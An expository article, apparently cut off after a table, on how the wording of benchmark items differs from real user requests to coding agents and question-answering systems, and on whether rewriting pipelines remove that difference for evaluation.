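# Benchmark wording and user wording: how the difference affects AI evaluation, and whether processing pipelines remove it

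## Who writes the test input, and why it matters

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a rule for scoring an AI system's outputs. Companies quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers use the scores to choose between products. The people who build the benchmark write the inputs themselves or select and tidy them from other sources. After release, the inputs come from users who want to fix a bug, get a picture for a flyer or find the date of an exam, and who often write no more than seems necessary. A benchmark score may or may not predict how well the system handles what these users write.

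A *benchmark item* is a test input that a benchmark's makers wrote or edited, together with a way to score the output. An *end-user request* is an input from someone who wants the result for their own purposes.

Some items come from domain experts. Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026), in *Design Theater*, tested tools that build web pages from a description. For each of 24 tasks, they chose two established design principles, then wrote a prompt whose scenario would call for those principles without naming them. Paid annotators, often crowdworkers who do small jobs online, write the items for other benchmarks. For systems that answer questions from a document collection, a language model often writes the test questions. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested a chatbot for students at a Warsaw university faculty with 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook produced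 from the faculty's web pages and documents.

Software benchmarks are a borderline case. SWE-bench, the best-known family of them, takes its tasks from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults in it as "issues". The person who filed the issue wanted the fault fixed, so the text was originally a kind of request, though one addressed to the project's maintainers. The benchmark's makers then filtered the issues or added to them. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a subset for which three software developers checked each of 1,699 problems, and only 500 were kept. A later version, SWE-bench Pro, adds to every task a list of requirements describing the behaviour that the tests will check.

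Benchmark makers word items carefully because an item has to be explicit for the score to be fair. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that a model tested on that benchmark receives a code repository and an issue description and changes the code. Small programs called unit tests then check whether the code behaves correctly. If the issue does not state what should happen when a file is empty, one competent programmer might return default values and another might raise a clear error message, but the tests may accept only one of these solutions. A benchmark built from raw user requests would therefore be more realistic but have noisier scores. Even carefully vetted items can be faulty. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, published by OpenAI, reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve. The audit found material flaws in the tests or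 description of 59.4% of them.

### One task in two wordings

*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) gives "this crashes on empty input—fix it" as an example of how a user might ask for a repair. The paper sorts the contents of a bug report into five kinds of information. The table uses these to compare that request with a full issue report, which is invented for illustration.

| Kind of information | Full issue report | One-line request |
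|---|---|---|
| Problem | The settings loader stops with an index error when the settings file is empty | It crashes on empty input |
| Desired behaviour | The loader should return the default settings and log a warning | – |
| Steps to reproduce | Create an empty file, then start the program with that file as its settings | – |
| Environment | Version 2.4 of the program, Python 3.12, Linux | – |
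| Additional information | The fault appeared after the last release | – |

Both texts ask for the same repair but differ in *wording*, which covers everything about how someone writes a request. Wording has two parts. *Style* is tone, sentence form, spelling and length, with the facts held fixed. *Information content* is the facts and requirements the request states.

A request's style and the information it contains can vary independently. "The program terminates abnormally upon receipt of empty input; kindly rectify this" is as formal as any issue report but gives a programmer no more information than the one-line complaint. Someone could also type every fact in the middle column in lower case, with two typos and no headings, without losing any information.

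The distinction matters because casual style and missing information call for different remedies. If casual style lowers a score, a machine should be able to fix the problem by rephrasing the request. Rephrasing cannot supply desired behaviour that the user never stated, so the system has to find it in the code, guess it or ask. Sparse requests are the usual case in practice. Kim and colleagues found that a bare problem statement, with at most some stray context, made up 88% of real first prompts but 7% of benchmark problems.

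*Topic*, meaning what the person wants done, is separate from wording but tends to change with it. SWE-bench tasks require changes to code. In the logs collected from programmers at work for *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), the most common specific request was for help understanding existing code. General chatbots show a similar mismatch. In chat logs from 2023 and 2024, Shen and Guestrin (2025, *Societal Impacts Research Requires Benchmarks for Creative Composition Tasks*) found several everyday uses that had no benchmark, including writing job-application materials and developing business ideas.

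In the Warsaw study, all three differ at once. One of its generated questions reads "What administric conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?" Students surveyed about what they had recently needed to know wrote things like "Timetable?" The student's question is shorter and blunter, doesn't say which timetable, and is about a different topic. When a system does worse on the students' questions, we can't tell from the drop alone which of these differences caused it. Kim and colleagues describe the same problem with benchmarks drawn from real coding sessions, where the task, the repository and the difficulty vary along with the way the user writes.

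### The systems, and the steps in front of them

Most of the evidence comes from four kinds of system. A *coding agent* is a language model that carries out programming tasks over many steps, using tools to read and edit files and run commands. *Retrieval-augmented generation* searches a document collection for passages relevant to a question, then has a language model write an answer from them; the Warsaw chatbot works this way. A *text-to-image model* produces a picture from a written description. An *interface generator*, such as Vercel's v0 or Bolt, turns a description into the code of a working web page or app. Evaluators often judge its output against design guidelines, published rules for good interfaces.

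Many products process the user's words before they reach the model that produces the result. A *pipeline* is the series of processing steps between the request and the final output, such as rewriting, retrieval, planning and generation. It may include a *rewriter*, a language model that rephrases or expands the request before the main system receives it. For example, an image service might turn "dog on a beach" into a paragraph about light, breed and camera angle. If such steps reliably turned every sparse request into something like a benchmark item, the original wording would matter much less. Whether they do has to be tested, and the answer could well be different for requests that lack an adjective than for requests that lack a requirement.

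### A shift in the mix of inputs

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the mix of inputs a system is tested on and the mix it receives in use. For example, a hypothetical system handles 90% of detailed requests and 50% of sparse ones. It scores 86% on a benchmark where 90% of the items are detailed. If 90% of users' requests are sparse, the same system succeeds 54% of the time.

The benchmark score is therefore misleading as an *absolute evaluation*, a claim about how well one system performs. It may still be sound as a *comparative evaluation*, a claim about which of several systems performs better, or by how much. Suppose system B handles 80% of detailed requests and 40% of sparse ones. B trails A by ten points on either mix, so a buyer who relied on the benchmark would correctly choose A. Now suppose system C handles 80% of detailed requests and 70% of sparse ones. C loses to A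 on the benchmark, 79% to 86%, but beats A among the users, 71% to 54%. The benchmark ranks A and B correctly because sparse wording lowers both systems' success rates by the same 40 points, but it misranks A and C because sparse wording lowers C's rate by only 10.

### Questions from people who had read the answer

Question-answering researchers faced this problem well before coding agents existed. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers looked at one paragraph at a time, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answer to each in the text. The researchers told them to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting in the interface.

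These precautions only partly worked. One question about a passage on the weather reads "What is another main form of precipitation besides drizzle, rain, snow, sleet and hail?" The answer is graupel, a kind of soft hail. The question names every form in the passage's list except the answer, and it is hard to imagine anyone asking it without that list in view.

Three years later, *Natural Questions*, by Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, reversed the order of work. It started with queries that several people had typed into Google, such as "can you make and receive calls in airplane mode", and annotators then looked for the answer on a Wikipedia page. They marked a passage as an answer for only 49% of the questions, whereas SQuAD's questions almost always have one because their writers started from the answer. Natural Questions is still selective. It keeps only queries of eight words or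 more, on the grounds that longer ones are harder, so it leaves out the shortest searches.

The difference between the two collections changed which system looked better. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) compared two ways of searching Wikipedia for the passage that holds an answer. BM25 is a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The other method was a neural network trained to match questions with passages even where the words differ. On SQuAD, BM25 led to the right answer for 33.2% of questions and the neural network for 20.2%. On Natural Questions, the neural network did better, with 33.3% to BM25's 26.5%.

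Their explanation is that writers who know the answer leave hints in the question, and that writers who have the passage in front of them also reuse its words, which helps word matching. Results on three other datasets fit this explanation. The trained method won where the askers did not know the answer, while word matching did slightly better on trivia questions, whose writers knew it. The size of the SQuAD gap is less reliable than its direction, because SQuAD draws on so few articles that a trained retriever learns poorly from it, and because word matching led by only 1.6 points on the development questions, a separate sample used while building the system.

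### The call for ecological validity

de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning (2020), in *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces*, turned such cases into a general criticism. They borrowed a term from psychology: a study has *ecological validity* to the degree that its findings hold in naturally occurring situations. For a system that people operate through language, they argued, research should start from a group of people who need help with some task, collect the language those people use while trying to do it, and finish by asking the same kind of people whether the system satisfies them.

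Most benchmarks of the time departed from this, and the paper sorts the departures into five types: artificial language, artificial tasks, writers who are not prospective users, scripts that influence the writers' wording, and interfaces that allow only one turn. In a dataset of restaurant bookings, for example, a participant working from written instructions asked for "a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese". The paper suggests that without a script, the request would more likely have been "Chinese restaurant".

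VQA, a large dataset of questions about photographs, cites help for visually impaired people as one motive, but its questions came from sighted crowdworkers who were told to stump a "smart robot". A later project, VizWiz, gathered questions from blind people about pictures they had taken themselves. These questions were conversational and sometimes incomplete, and about a fifth required reading text in the image. Models built for VQA struggled with VizWiz, but the photographs differed as well as the wording, since many were blurred or missed their subject.

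The main argument against the critics is that real requests are expensive and difficult to obtain. Companies that log them rarely release them because of privacy and commercial value. Lee and colleagues documented SQuAD's biases but still considered methods like SQuAD's necessary for collecting data at scale. De Vries and colleagues proposed a compromise in which models are still trained on cheap data but tested on a smaller set of ecologically valid inputs. Such a test set is also difficult to build, because collections of real requests have their own biases. The programmers in SWE-chat, for example, are open-source developers who chose to have their sessions recorded in public.

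Three empirical questions remain. The first is how much benchmark items differ from end-user requests, and how much of a score depends on that difference. The second is whether a pipeline removes the difference. The standard is *convergence across wordings*, which means that outputs for different wordings of a task differ no more than repeated outputs for a single wording. The third is whether the system that does best on benchmark items also does best on the requests people send.

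## What would have to be true for wording not to matter

The difference between benchmark wording and user wording can be harmless in two ways. User wording may lower every system's score by the same amount, in which case benchmark scores are too high but comparisons between systems still hold. Or a pipeline may turn different wordings of a task into equivalent outputs, in which case the scores hold too.

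### A score as a sum of effects

Suppose several systems attempt the same tasks, and each task comes in more than one wording. Let Y(m, w) be the average score of system m on wording w. It is the sum of four parts:

Y(m, w) = μ + a(m) + b(w) + c(m, w)

Here μ is the mean score over all systems and wordings. The system effect a(m) is system m's average minus μ, and the wording effect b(w) is wording w's average minus μ. The *interaction* c(m, w) is the remainder, the part of a wording's effect that differs from system to system. Any table of scores can be split this way, because c is whatever the other terms leave over, so the substantive claim is that c is zero, or at least small.

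In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) used this statistical model with an added term for chance variation between runs. They had 12 language models answer each of ten prompts about uses for a plastic bottle 100 times. For each language model and prompt, the interaction was the gap between the observed average score and the one expected from the language model's and the prompt's separate averages.

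If systems A and B receive the same wording, subtracting B's score from A's gives:

Y(A, w) − Y(B, w) = [a(A) − a(B)] + [c(A, w) − c(B, w)]

The terms μ and b(w) appear in both scores, so they cancel in the difference, but the interaction terms remain. The term b(w) cancels only because both scores use the same wording w. If one company quotes a score on detailed issue reports and another quotes a score on one-line requests, the difference between the scores includes the effect of the different wordings.

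An absolute evaluation has no such subtraction, so it needs both b and c to be the same for the benchmark and the users. Generalizability theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, makes the same distinction. Kishore (2026) explains in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* that *relative error* contains only the effects that reorder the things being scored, while *absolute error* also includes the effects that move all scores up or down together. In Kishore's example, which uses simulated data on language models grading learners' answers, one model with one grading prompt had a reliability of 0.74 for ranking the answers and 0.67 for stating their level, where 1 would be perfect.

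### When a comparison survives

Let L(m) be the number of points system m loses when the wording changes from the benchmark's to the users', and let D be A's lead over B on the benchmark wording. On the users' wording, A's lead is:

D − [L(A) − L(B)]

The table uses invented scores to illustrate two possible outcomes.

| | Benchmark wording | User wording, equal losses | User wording, unequal losses |
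|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 70 (loses 10) | 68 (loses 12) |
| System B | 75 | 65 (loses 10) | 71 (loses 4) |
| A's lead | 5 | 5 | −3 |

The size of A's lead stays the same only if L(A) = L(B), as in the equal-losses column. But A stays ahead as long as L(A) − L(B) is smaller than D. In the unequal-losses case, A loses eight points more than B, which is more than its five-point lead, so B comes out ahead. If A had lost only eight points in total, it would still have led by one.

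The four parts of the model explain this reversal. The mean of the scores 80, 75, 68 and 71 is 73.5. A's average is half a point above that and B's is half a point below, so the system effects give A a lead of only one point. The interaction is +2 for A and −2 for B on the benchmark wording, and the reverse on the users' wording, so it adds four points to A's lead on the benchmark and subtracts four among the users. Most of the lead a buyer would have seen came from a good match between A and the way the benchmark's makers write.

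A whole *ranking* survives if the order condition holds for every pair of neighbours, because it then holds for all the other pairs too. A ranking is certainly safe if the spread between the largest and smallest loss is less than the narrowest gap between neighbours, but it can also survive a larger spread. If an imaginary system C has 74 points, one behind B, and A, B and C lose 10, 10 and 15 points, C falls further behind and the order stays the same. If C loses only 8, it overtakes B by 66 to 65, but A stays first with 70, so the change doesn't matter to someone who just wants the best system. In Haase and colleagues' originality scores, Gemini 3 Pro ranked first or second on every prompt, while Grok 4.1 came first on one prompt and fell to eleventh on others.

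The argument so far has treated D as an exact number, which it never is in practice. *New Report*, published in 2026 by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first and not on the second, because a different draw of questions might have favoured the other model. But that wider population still consists of questions like the benchmark's, so testing on a larger number of detailed issue reports would give a buyer a better estimate of D but no information about L(A) or L(B).

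### Ceilings and floors

Scores have a maximum and a minimum, and a system scoring near either limit can't move much further towards it. This can create an interaction between system and wording when systems don't actually differ in how they handle wording, or hide a real difference.

The web-page generators that Imteyaz and colleagues tested show a floor effect. Eight of the 24 tasks, with two design principles each, concerned how a page behaves in use, for example whether people can undo a mistake. ChatGPT implemented about 6 of these 16 principles, Bolt, v0 and Claude implemented one each, and Firebase Studio implemented none. The four low scores are close together because nearly all the tools failed, and Imteyaz and colleagues warn against reading the narrow range as similar quality. If every tool implemented none of the principles under a terser wording, ChatGPT's score would fall by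 38 percentage points and Firebase Studio's would not change. The statistical model would then estimate a large interaction between tool and wording, but this would not be evidence that Firebase Studio handles terse requests better.

A ceiling has the opposite effect and can hide differences. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), language models graded reference answers, which were good by design. On two of the tasks the average grade was above 4.5, which left little room for grades to differ between prompting strategies. Grades for the outputs of real systems varied more. A benchmark of very explicit items could hide differences between systems in the same way. Two systems might score 99% and 98% on it but 85% and 60% on sparse requests (these figures are also invented).

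Even away from the limits, whether wording and system interact can depend on the scale. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) describes item response theory, a family of statistical models that places a system's ability and a question's difficulty on a *logit* scale, meaning the logarithm of the odds of success. Suppose a sparse wording halves every system's odds. All systems then lose the same amount in logits, so there is no interaction on that scale. A system that succeeds 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1, which fall to 9.5 to 1, or 90.5%. A system at 80% has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2 to 1, or 66.7%. The first loses 4.5 percentage points and the second loses 13.3, so the gap between them widens from 15 points to almost 24. The order is the same on either scale, so a claim about which system is better depends less on the choice of scale than a claim about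 how much better it is.

### Two wordings, one intermediate text

The other way for wording to be harmless is for the pipeline to remove its effect. A rewriter r turns the request's wording w into an intermediate text r(w), and the rest of the pipeline, g, turns that text into the output g(r(w)). If two wordings w₁ and w₂ give r(w₁) = r(w₂), g receives the same text in both cases and the outputs can differ only by chance. For example, a rewriter might reduce both "it crashes on empty input" and "the program terminates abnormally upon receipt of empty input" to "Fault: crash. Trigger: empty input."

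This argument holds only under two conditions. First, the two wordings must produce the same *distribution* of intermediate texts, because a rewriter is usually a language model whose output varies from run to run. Second, g must not also receive the original request, because the wording could then affect its output directly.

Identical intermediate texts are sufficient for the outputs to converge, but not necessary. A coding agent given two different descriptions of the same crash may open the same file, find the same missing check and write the same repair. A difference between the rewritten prompts therefore does not show whether the outputs differ.

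Missing information is a harder case. Of the two requests in the earlier example, only the full issue report states the desired behaviour. A rewriter that turns both into the same text must either delete that requirement from the full report or add it to the short one. Deleting it harms the user who wrote it down, and adding it requires information about what the other user wanted.

### What a rewriter cannot recover

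A result from information theory, the *data-processing inequality*, limits what the rewriter can know. Let V be the behaviour the user wants, W the request and Z the rewritten request. If the rewriter has no source but W, then V can influence Z only by way of W. The *mutual information* I(V; Z) measures, in bits, how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about V. The inequality states that:

I(V; Z) ≤ I(V; W)

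Processing a request cannot increase the information it carries about what the user wants. Suppose a program could do four things when its settings file is empty: load the defaults, show an error, create a new file, or ask the person running it. If the one-line request leaves all four equally likely, the uncertainty is two bits, and it is still two bits after the request is rewritten. The rewriter may produce a long and precise specification, but it will specify the wrong behaviour three times out of four.

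*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) applies the inequality to data summarised in words. If an analyst summarises a table of figures in a sentence, no model can recover the table from that sentence. The paper also uses Fano's inequality to convert the remaining uncertainty into a minimum error rate.

Peng (2026), in *Intent Signal Theory*, makes the same argument about prompts. In Peng's example, a user with business customers in mind asks for "a competitive analysis for our product", and the model returns a polished analysis of the consumer market. Peng divides what a user leaves out into a public part, which a model can predict from its training because most people would want the same thing, and a private part, which is specific to that user. The private part is lost if the model has no other source for it.

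The mathematics is uncontroversial, but the conclusion depends on how much of what users omit is private. If 70% of users with an empty settings file want the defaults, a rewriter that always specifies the defaults will be right 70% of the time. A better model may learn that 70% figure more accurately, but it still can't tell which users are in the other 30%. Peng cites a companion experiment that removed one element of a request at a time and checked whether models restored the intended content. They could do so in 31.5% of the combinations of element, model and language. Recovery was most common in travel planning, where people's wishes are more conventional than in business and technical work. These results depend on Peng's scheme for dividing up a request, so they are only a rough guide to other tasks.

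Besides guessing, a system can look elsewhere for the unstated assumptions and requirements that a complete solution needs, which *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) calls *implicit information*. A coding agent might read the project's other loaders and find that they all return defaults. With this added context, C, the limit becomes I(V; W, C), which can be much higher than I(V; W). The system can also ask the user, who is the only complete source. Because these sources can add information, Peng excludes retrieval, memory and further turns of conversation from the theorem. Whether real pipelines use them well has to be tested by experiment.

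Rewriting can still be useful, because the inequality limits how much information a text contains, not how easily a model can use it. A muddled, misspelled request may contain every fact the task needs, yet a model that handles muddle badly may do better with a tidier version. A rewriter can also help by adding requirements from general knowledge. For example, it could specify that a web page's text should be legible, which users rarely mention but would rarely object to.

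### How to test for convergence

A test of convergence runs each of several wordings of one task several times. It compares d(within), the average distance between two outputs for the same wording, with d(between), the average distance between two outputs for different wordings. The outputs converge if d(between) is no larger than d(within), apart from sampling error.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, turn this idea into a formal test for two inputs. They collect an equal number of outputs for each input and compute how similar any two outputs are, using an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They measure how much the similarities among the original input's outputs differ from the similarities between the two inputs' outputs. To find out how large a difference chance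 alone would produce, they repeatedly shuffle all the outputs into two groups and recalculate it. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the random ones, the change of input had an effect.

Rauba and colleagues point out that if the test finds no effect, this means only that no shift in meaning was detectable with the chosen measure of similarity. An embedding model might not distinguish two web pages that differ only in the line of code that makes a menu work from the keyboard.

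The test can have too many runs as well as too few. With very many, it will detect differences that nobody cares about. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a small Llama model whether the statistician R.A. Fisher was great, using two trivially different wordings. Over 168,700 runs of each, it answered "yes" about 87.0% of the time to one and 94.8% to the other. They propose that users first specify a set of wordings they regard as equivalent, then test whether a new wording's responses are close to those for at least one member of the set.

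A test with few runs may find no difference because it had little chance of finding one. An *equivalence test* deals with this by starting from the assumption that there is a difference at least as large as a set margin. *GENIE* (2026), which introduces a measure of how novel a text is, uses one to check whether paraphrasing affects such measures. The test assumes that paraphrasing shifts the average score by at least 0.2 standard deviations, and a measure counts as robust only if the data rule out a shift that large in either direction. A claim that a pipeline makes outputs converge needs a test of this kind, with a margin chosen in advance.

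The test should also look at individual outputs, not only average scores. *Say It Another Way* (2025) notes that a paired test can find no change in a model's accuracy under paraphrase even when many of its answers changed, because about as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Such a wording has no effect under the additive model above, but it does affect a user whose answer went from right to wrong.

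Repeated runs are the right baseline for convergence, but they can't show why two wordings lead to different outputs. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the DeepSeek-R1 model changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Harmlessly paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, a statistically indistinguishable share, so the first figure alone isn't evidence of gender bias. Similarly, deleting the desired behaviour from a bug report also changes its length and phrasing, so the result needs comparing with a paraphrase that keeps all the facts. Without repeated runs, even the paraphrase figure is too high, because any run-to-run variation that isn't measured separately is attributed to the prompt (*Brittlebench*, 2026).

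### Convergence is not correctness

A pipeline that returned the same blank page for every request would pass any test of convergence. Less extreme cases are easy to miss. When Imteyaz and colleagues gave their five tools the same prompts, the pages looked alike in layout and general appearance, but the tools implemented only about half of the design principles the prompts called for. Although this similarity was between tools rather than wordings, it shows that agreement is a poor sign of quality.

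A language model grader can also overrate generic outputs. In the companion experiment that Peng cites, some outputs had the expected structure but replaced the user's particular wishes with common defaults. The model grader gave these outputs 5.0 for how well they met the user's goal, while people who rated 60 of them gave an average of 3.12. A rewriter that fills every gap with the most common choice would probably produce this kind of output and make it look consistent across wordings.

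Researchers who study image classifiers call the underlying fault excessive invariance, meaning that a model is too unresponsive to changes that matter to the task. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed that neural networks are too invariant to many relevant changes and also too sensitive to irrelevant ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studies excessive invariance using images altered so that the correct label changes but the classifier's answer stays the same. It describes a trade-off between the two faults, which suggests that reducing one can make the other worse.

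Something similar could happen with requests. Someone who asks for "a simple page with our opening hours" may want exactly that, and a rewriter that turns every request into a benchmark-like specification would give them a site with five sections and a newsletter form. Style can also be informative, since a question in a child's spelling probably calls for an answer a child can follow. A good pipeline would respond only to differences in wording that affect what the user wants, so somebody has to decide which ones do. Kishore asks people who paraphrase grading instructions to make the same distinction, and treats a version that adds a criterion as a different instrument rather than a rewording of the old one.

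### One shared pipeline or one in each product

A test can put the same rewriter in front of every system, or it can test finished products that each have their own. A shared rewriter makes comparisons safe if it turns both wordings into the same text, because each system then receives one input instead of two and neither the wording effect nor the interaction can arise. Otherwise the systems still receive different texts for different wordings, and they may respond differently. Suppose a shared rewriter expands a one-line bug report and guesses wrongly that an empty file should raise an error. System A follows the specification exactly, while System B checks the surrounding code first and returns the defaults. A loses more from the sparse wording than B does, even though both received the text from the same rewriter.

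With separate pipelines, the interaction includes differences between the rewriters as well as between the models. For example, one product may ask a clarifying question where another guesses. The interaction can still be zero if every product converges on its own or if their losses happen to be equal, but nothing about the arrangement makes this likely. A researcher comparing models would want to test them with the shared rewriter, while a buyer would want to test the products as sold.

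Evidence from coding agents suggests that the software around a model can change the result of a close comparison. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reanalysed 22,198 trials from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The trials ran 17 models under six *harnesses*. A harness is the software that gives an agent its standing instructions and tools and runs its steps in a loop. The paper estimated that the interaction between model and harness has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. The trials varied the harness and not the users' wording, so this figure does not estimate c(m, w). It does show that when all models run in one harness, the differences between them depend partly on which harness is used. If the interaction terms of two models are independent, the difference between those terms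 has a standard deviation of about 5 points, as large as A's lead over B in the example.

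## How real requests differ from benchmark items

Researchers can measure how much benchmark wording differs from user wording by collecting and comparing both kinds of text, without running any AI system. The comparison can show whether real requests differ mainly in style or in information content, but not how the difference affects scores.

### Coding requests

The most detailed comparison comes from coding. Kim and colleagues compared 718 requests that programmers typed to coding agents with 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The requests come from SWE-chat, a dataset that Baumann and colleagues assembled from the public logs of programmers who use Entire, an open-source tool that records coding-agent sessions.

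Kim and colleagues filtered 5,851 sessions to find requests that users had written themselves. They kept only the first message of each session, because SWE-bench also gives an agent one text and no further conversation. They then selected the messages that asked for new code or for debugging, which left 1,589. More than half of these were not the user's own writing. Language models had written 542, nearly all of them plans by the coding agent Claude Code that the log listed as user messages. Other tools had inserted text into 273 more. The researchers also removed 56 messages that either followed a template of unknown origin or contained little more than a link or a command.

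The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to class each text as a bug fix or a feature request and to label the kinds of information it contained. For bug fixes, they used the five kinds introduced earlier. For feature requests, they used three, which were the feature itself, the motivation for it and additional information. These categories follow GitHub's default forms for reporting issues. The table shows the share of texts that contain each kind.

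| Kind of information | Real requests | Benchmark items |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bug fixes: steps to reproduce | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bug fixes: environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Bug fixes: additional information | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| Feature requests: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Feature requests: additional information | 29.6% | 53.4% |

Nearly all real requests and benchmark items state the problem or the feature, so they differ in what else they include. Real requests contain 1.4 kinds of information on average, compared with 2.9 for benchmark items. The problem statement is the only content in 64% of real requests and 2.5% of benchmark items. Adding the texts that have a problem statement plus additional information gives the 88% and 7% quoted earlier.

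Some of these gaps matter less than others. An agent working on a programmer's own machine can look up the Python version, so the programmer has little reason to type it. The desired behaviour and the motivation for a feature are harder to look up. These have the widest gaps in the table, and they also affected agents' success the most in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

Part of the gap comes from text that no issue reporter wrote. For SWE-bench Pro, Kim and colleagues treated the requirements that the benchmark's makers added to each task as part of the problem statement. This is the right comparison for studying what a tested agent receives, but it probably overstates how often people who file issues spell out the behaviour they want. The categories also measure programmers' messages against a form those programmers never saw, and an instruction about which file to change, for example,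 has no category of its own.

The paper describes style along four dimensions. *Formality* separates casual from formal writing. *Sentence type* distinguishes, among others, commands ("fix the crash") from statements ("the loader crashes"). *Certainty* is how confident the writer sounds, and *perspective* is whether the text is in the first person. Real requests differ sharply from benchmark items in formality and sentence type. Real requests are casual in 87% of cases and contain commands in 51%, whereas benchmark items are formal in 94% of cases and rely on statements in about 89%. This makes sense because programmers give instructions to an agent but report problems to a project's maintainers. Certainty and perspective show no consistent difference.

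These percentages depend on a language model's judgement. When two people labelled a sample of the real requests for formality, they agreed on 82%, and GPT-5.4 matched their final verdict on 88%. The labels for kinds of information were better, with 93% fully appropriate. Errors of this size could move a figure by several points, but they couldn't produce a gap between 5% and 73%.

Real requests and benchmark items differ much less in length than in content. The real requests average 1,427 characters, and the averages for four SWE benchmarks run from 1,672 to 2,776. Benchmark items are 1.2 to 1.9 times as long on average, but almost 14 times as likely to state the desired behaviour of a bug fix. One reason may be that pasted error messages count as part of the problem statement, so a programmer can paste a page of output, add "fix this", and send a long message that contains only one kind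 of information. The average could also combine one-line requests with very long ones. Either way, the length of a request is a poor guide to how much it leaves out.

### What the first message leaves out

Programmers rarely send a coding agent just one message. By September 2026, the SWE-chat dataset held almost 18,000 sessions with more than 229,000 user prompts, or about 13 per session. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts. They reported that something still failed, rejected the work, or corrected the agent, often by supplying information it had lacked. Baumann and colleagues call the most common type of user the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal but corrects the details. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

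A user who leaves a requirement out of the first message may still state it later. Some users may wait to see what the agent does and then say what is wrong. A SWE-bench item has no second turn, so the first message is still the right comparison, but it understates how much users tell an agent over a whole session. Language models assigned the labels for user types and pushback, and Baumann and colleagues warn against taking those labels at face value.

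The comparison also covers only part of what programmers ask for. The 1,589 messages about new code or debugging were 27% of the first messages in Kim and colleagues' initial set of sessions. SWE-bench has no comparable items for the other 73%, which had a different purpose, such as understanding existing code, or fitted none of the specific categories.

SWE-chat's volunteers may also be unusual. They adopted a new tool early, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. Programmers at companies with private code may write differently, and nobody has published comparable logs from them. SWE-chat also misses sessions in which the user abandons the agent's work entirely, because these leave no public record. If vague requests fail more often than detailed ones, some of the vaguest would be missing from the data, and real requests would be even less detailed than the table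 suggests.

### Questions to search systems

Researchers studying systems that answer questions from a document collection have compared real users' questions with benchmark questions written by a language model. These studies don't measure how questions written by a human expert would differ from users' questions.

Kucia and Gawlik collected 322 distinct questions from 89 students in their Warsaw survey. The students' questions average 6.8 words, while the 1,851 questions generated by Gemini Notebook average 15.7. A randomly chosen generated question is nearly always longer than a randomly chosen student question.

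The topics differ as well. Class schedules account for 27% of the students' questions and 8% of the generated ones. The academic calendar accounts for 7.5% of the students' questions but is not a category in the generated set. Questions about thesis procedures are five times as common in the generated set as in the students' set. Gemini Notebook spread its questions over 165 web pages and documents, whereas the students' questions led to only 53. One page, the university calendar, answers a quarter of the students' questions that any page could answer.

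No single page in the collection answered 157 of the 322 student questions (49%). Some needed live data or personal details, and others were too ambiguous to match to a page. A generated question always has a source because the language model writes it from a document. SQuAD and Natural Questions differ in the same way, because crowdworkers wrote SQuAD's questions from passages, while Natural Questions uses real search queries.

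Kucia and Gawlik measured the difference in topics between the two sets with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits when two sets have the same mix of topics and 1 bit when they have no topic in common. The divergence was 0.203 bits. The much larger size of the generated set doesn't explain this difference, because random samples of 165 generated questions differed from the full generated set by only 0.016 bits on average.

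However, the students were recalling past needs on a survey form, whereas a log would record what they typed to a chatbot when they wanted an answer. A form may encourage short entries, and it doesn't show what a student would have typed next if the first answer hadn't addressed the request.

*The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) avoids this problem. It compares 1,000 queries from the production logs of lex.dk, the Danish national encyclopedia, with three synthetic sets of the same size. For the first set, GPT-5.2 wrote queries that a given encyclopedia article could answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, then rewrote each query as a short keyword phrase for the second set and as a natural question for the third.

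| | Real queries | GPT-5.2's originals | Keyword rewrites | Question rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 7.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| One word only | 8.8% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 16 words or more | 6.6% | 67.7% | 0.5% | 39.4% |
| Keyword style | 40.4% | 39.7% | 94.8% | 4.8% |
| Well-formed | 21.0% | 65.3% | 38.1% | 97.5% |
| Contains a question mark | 29.8% | 85.5% | 10.6% | 98.7% |

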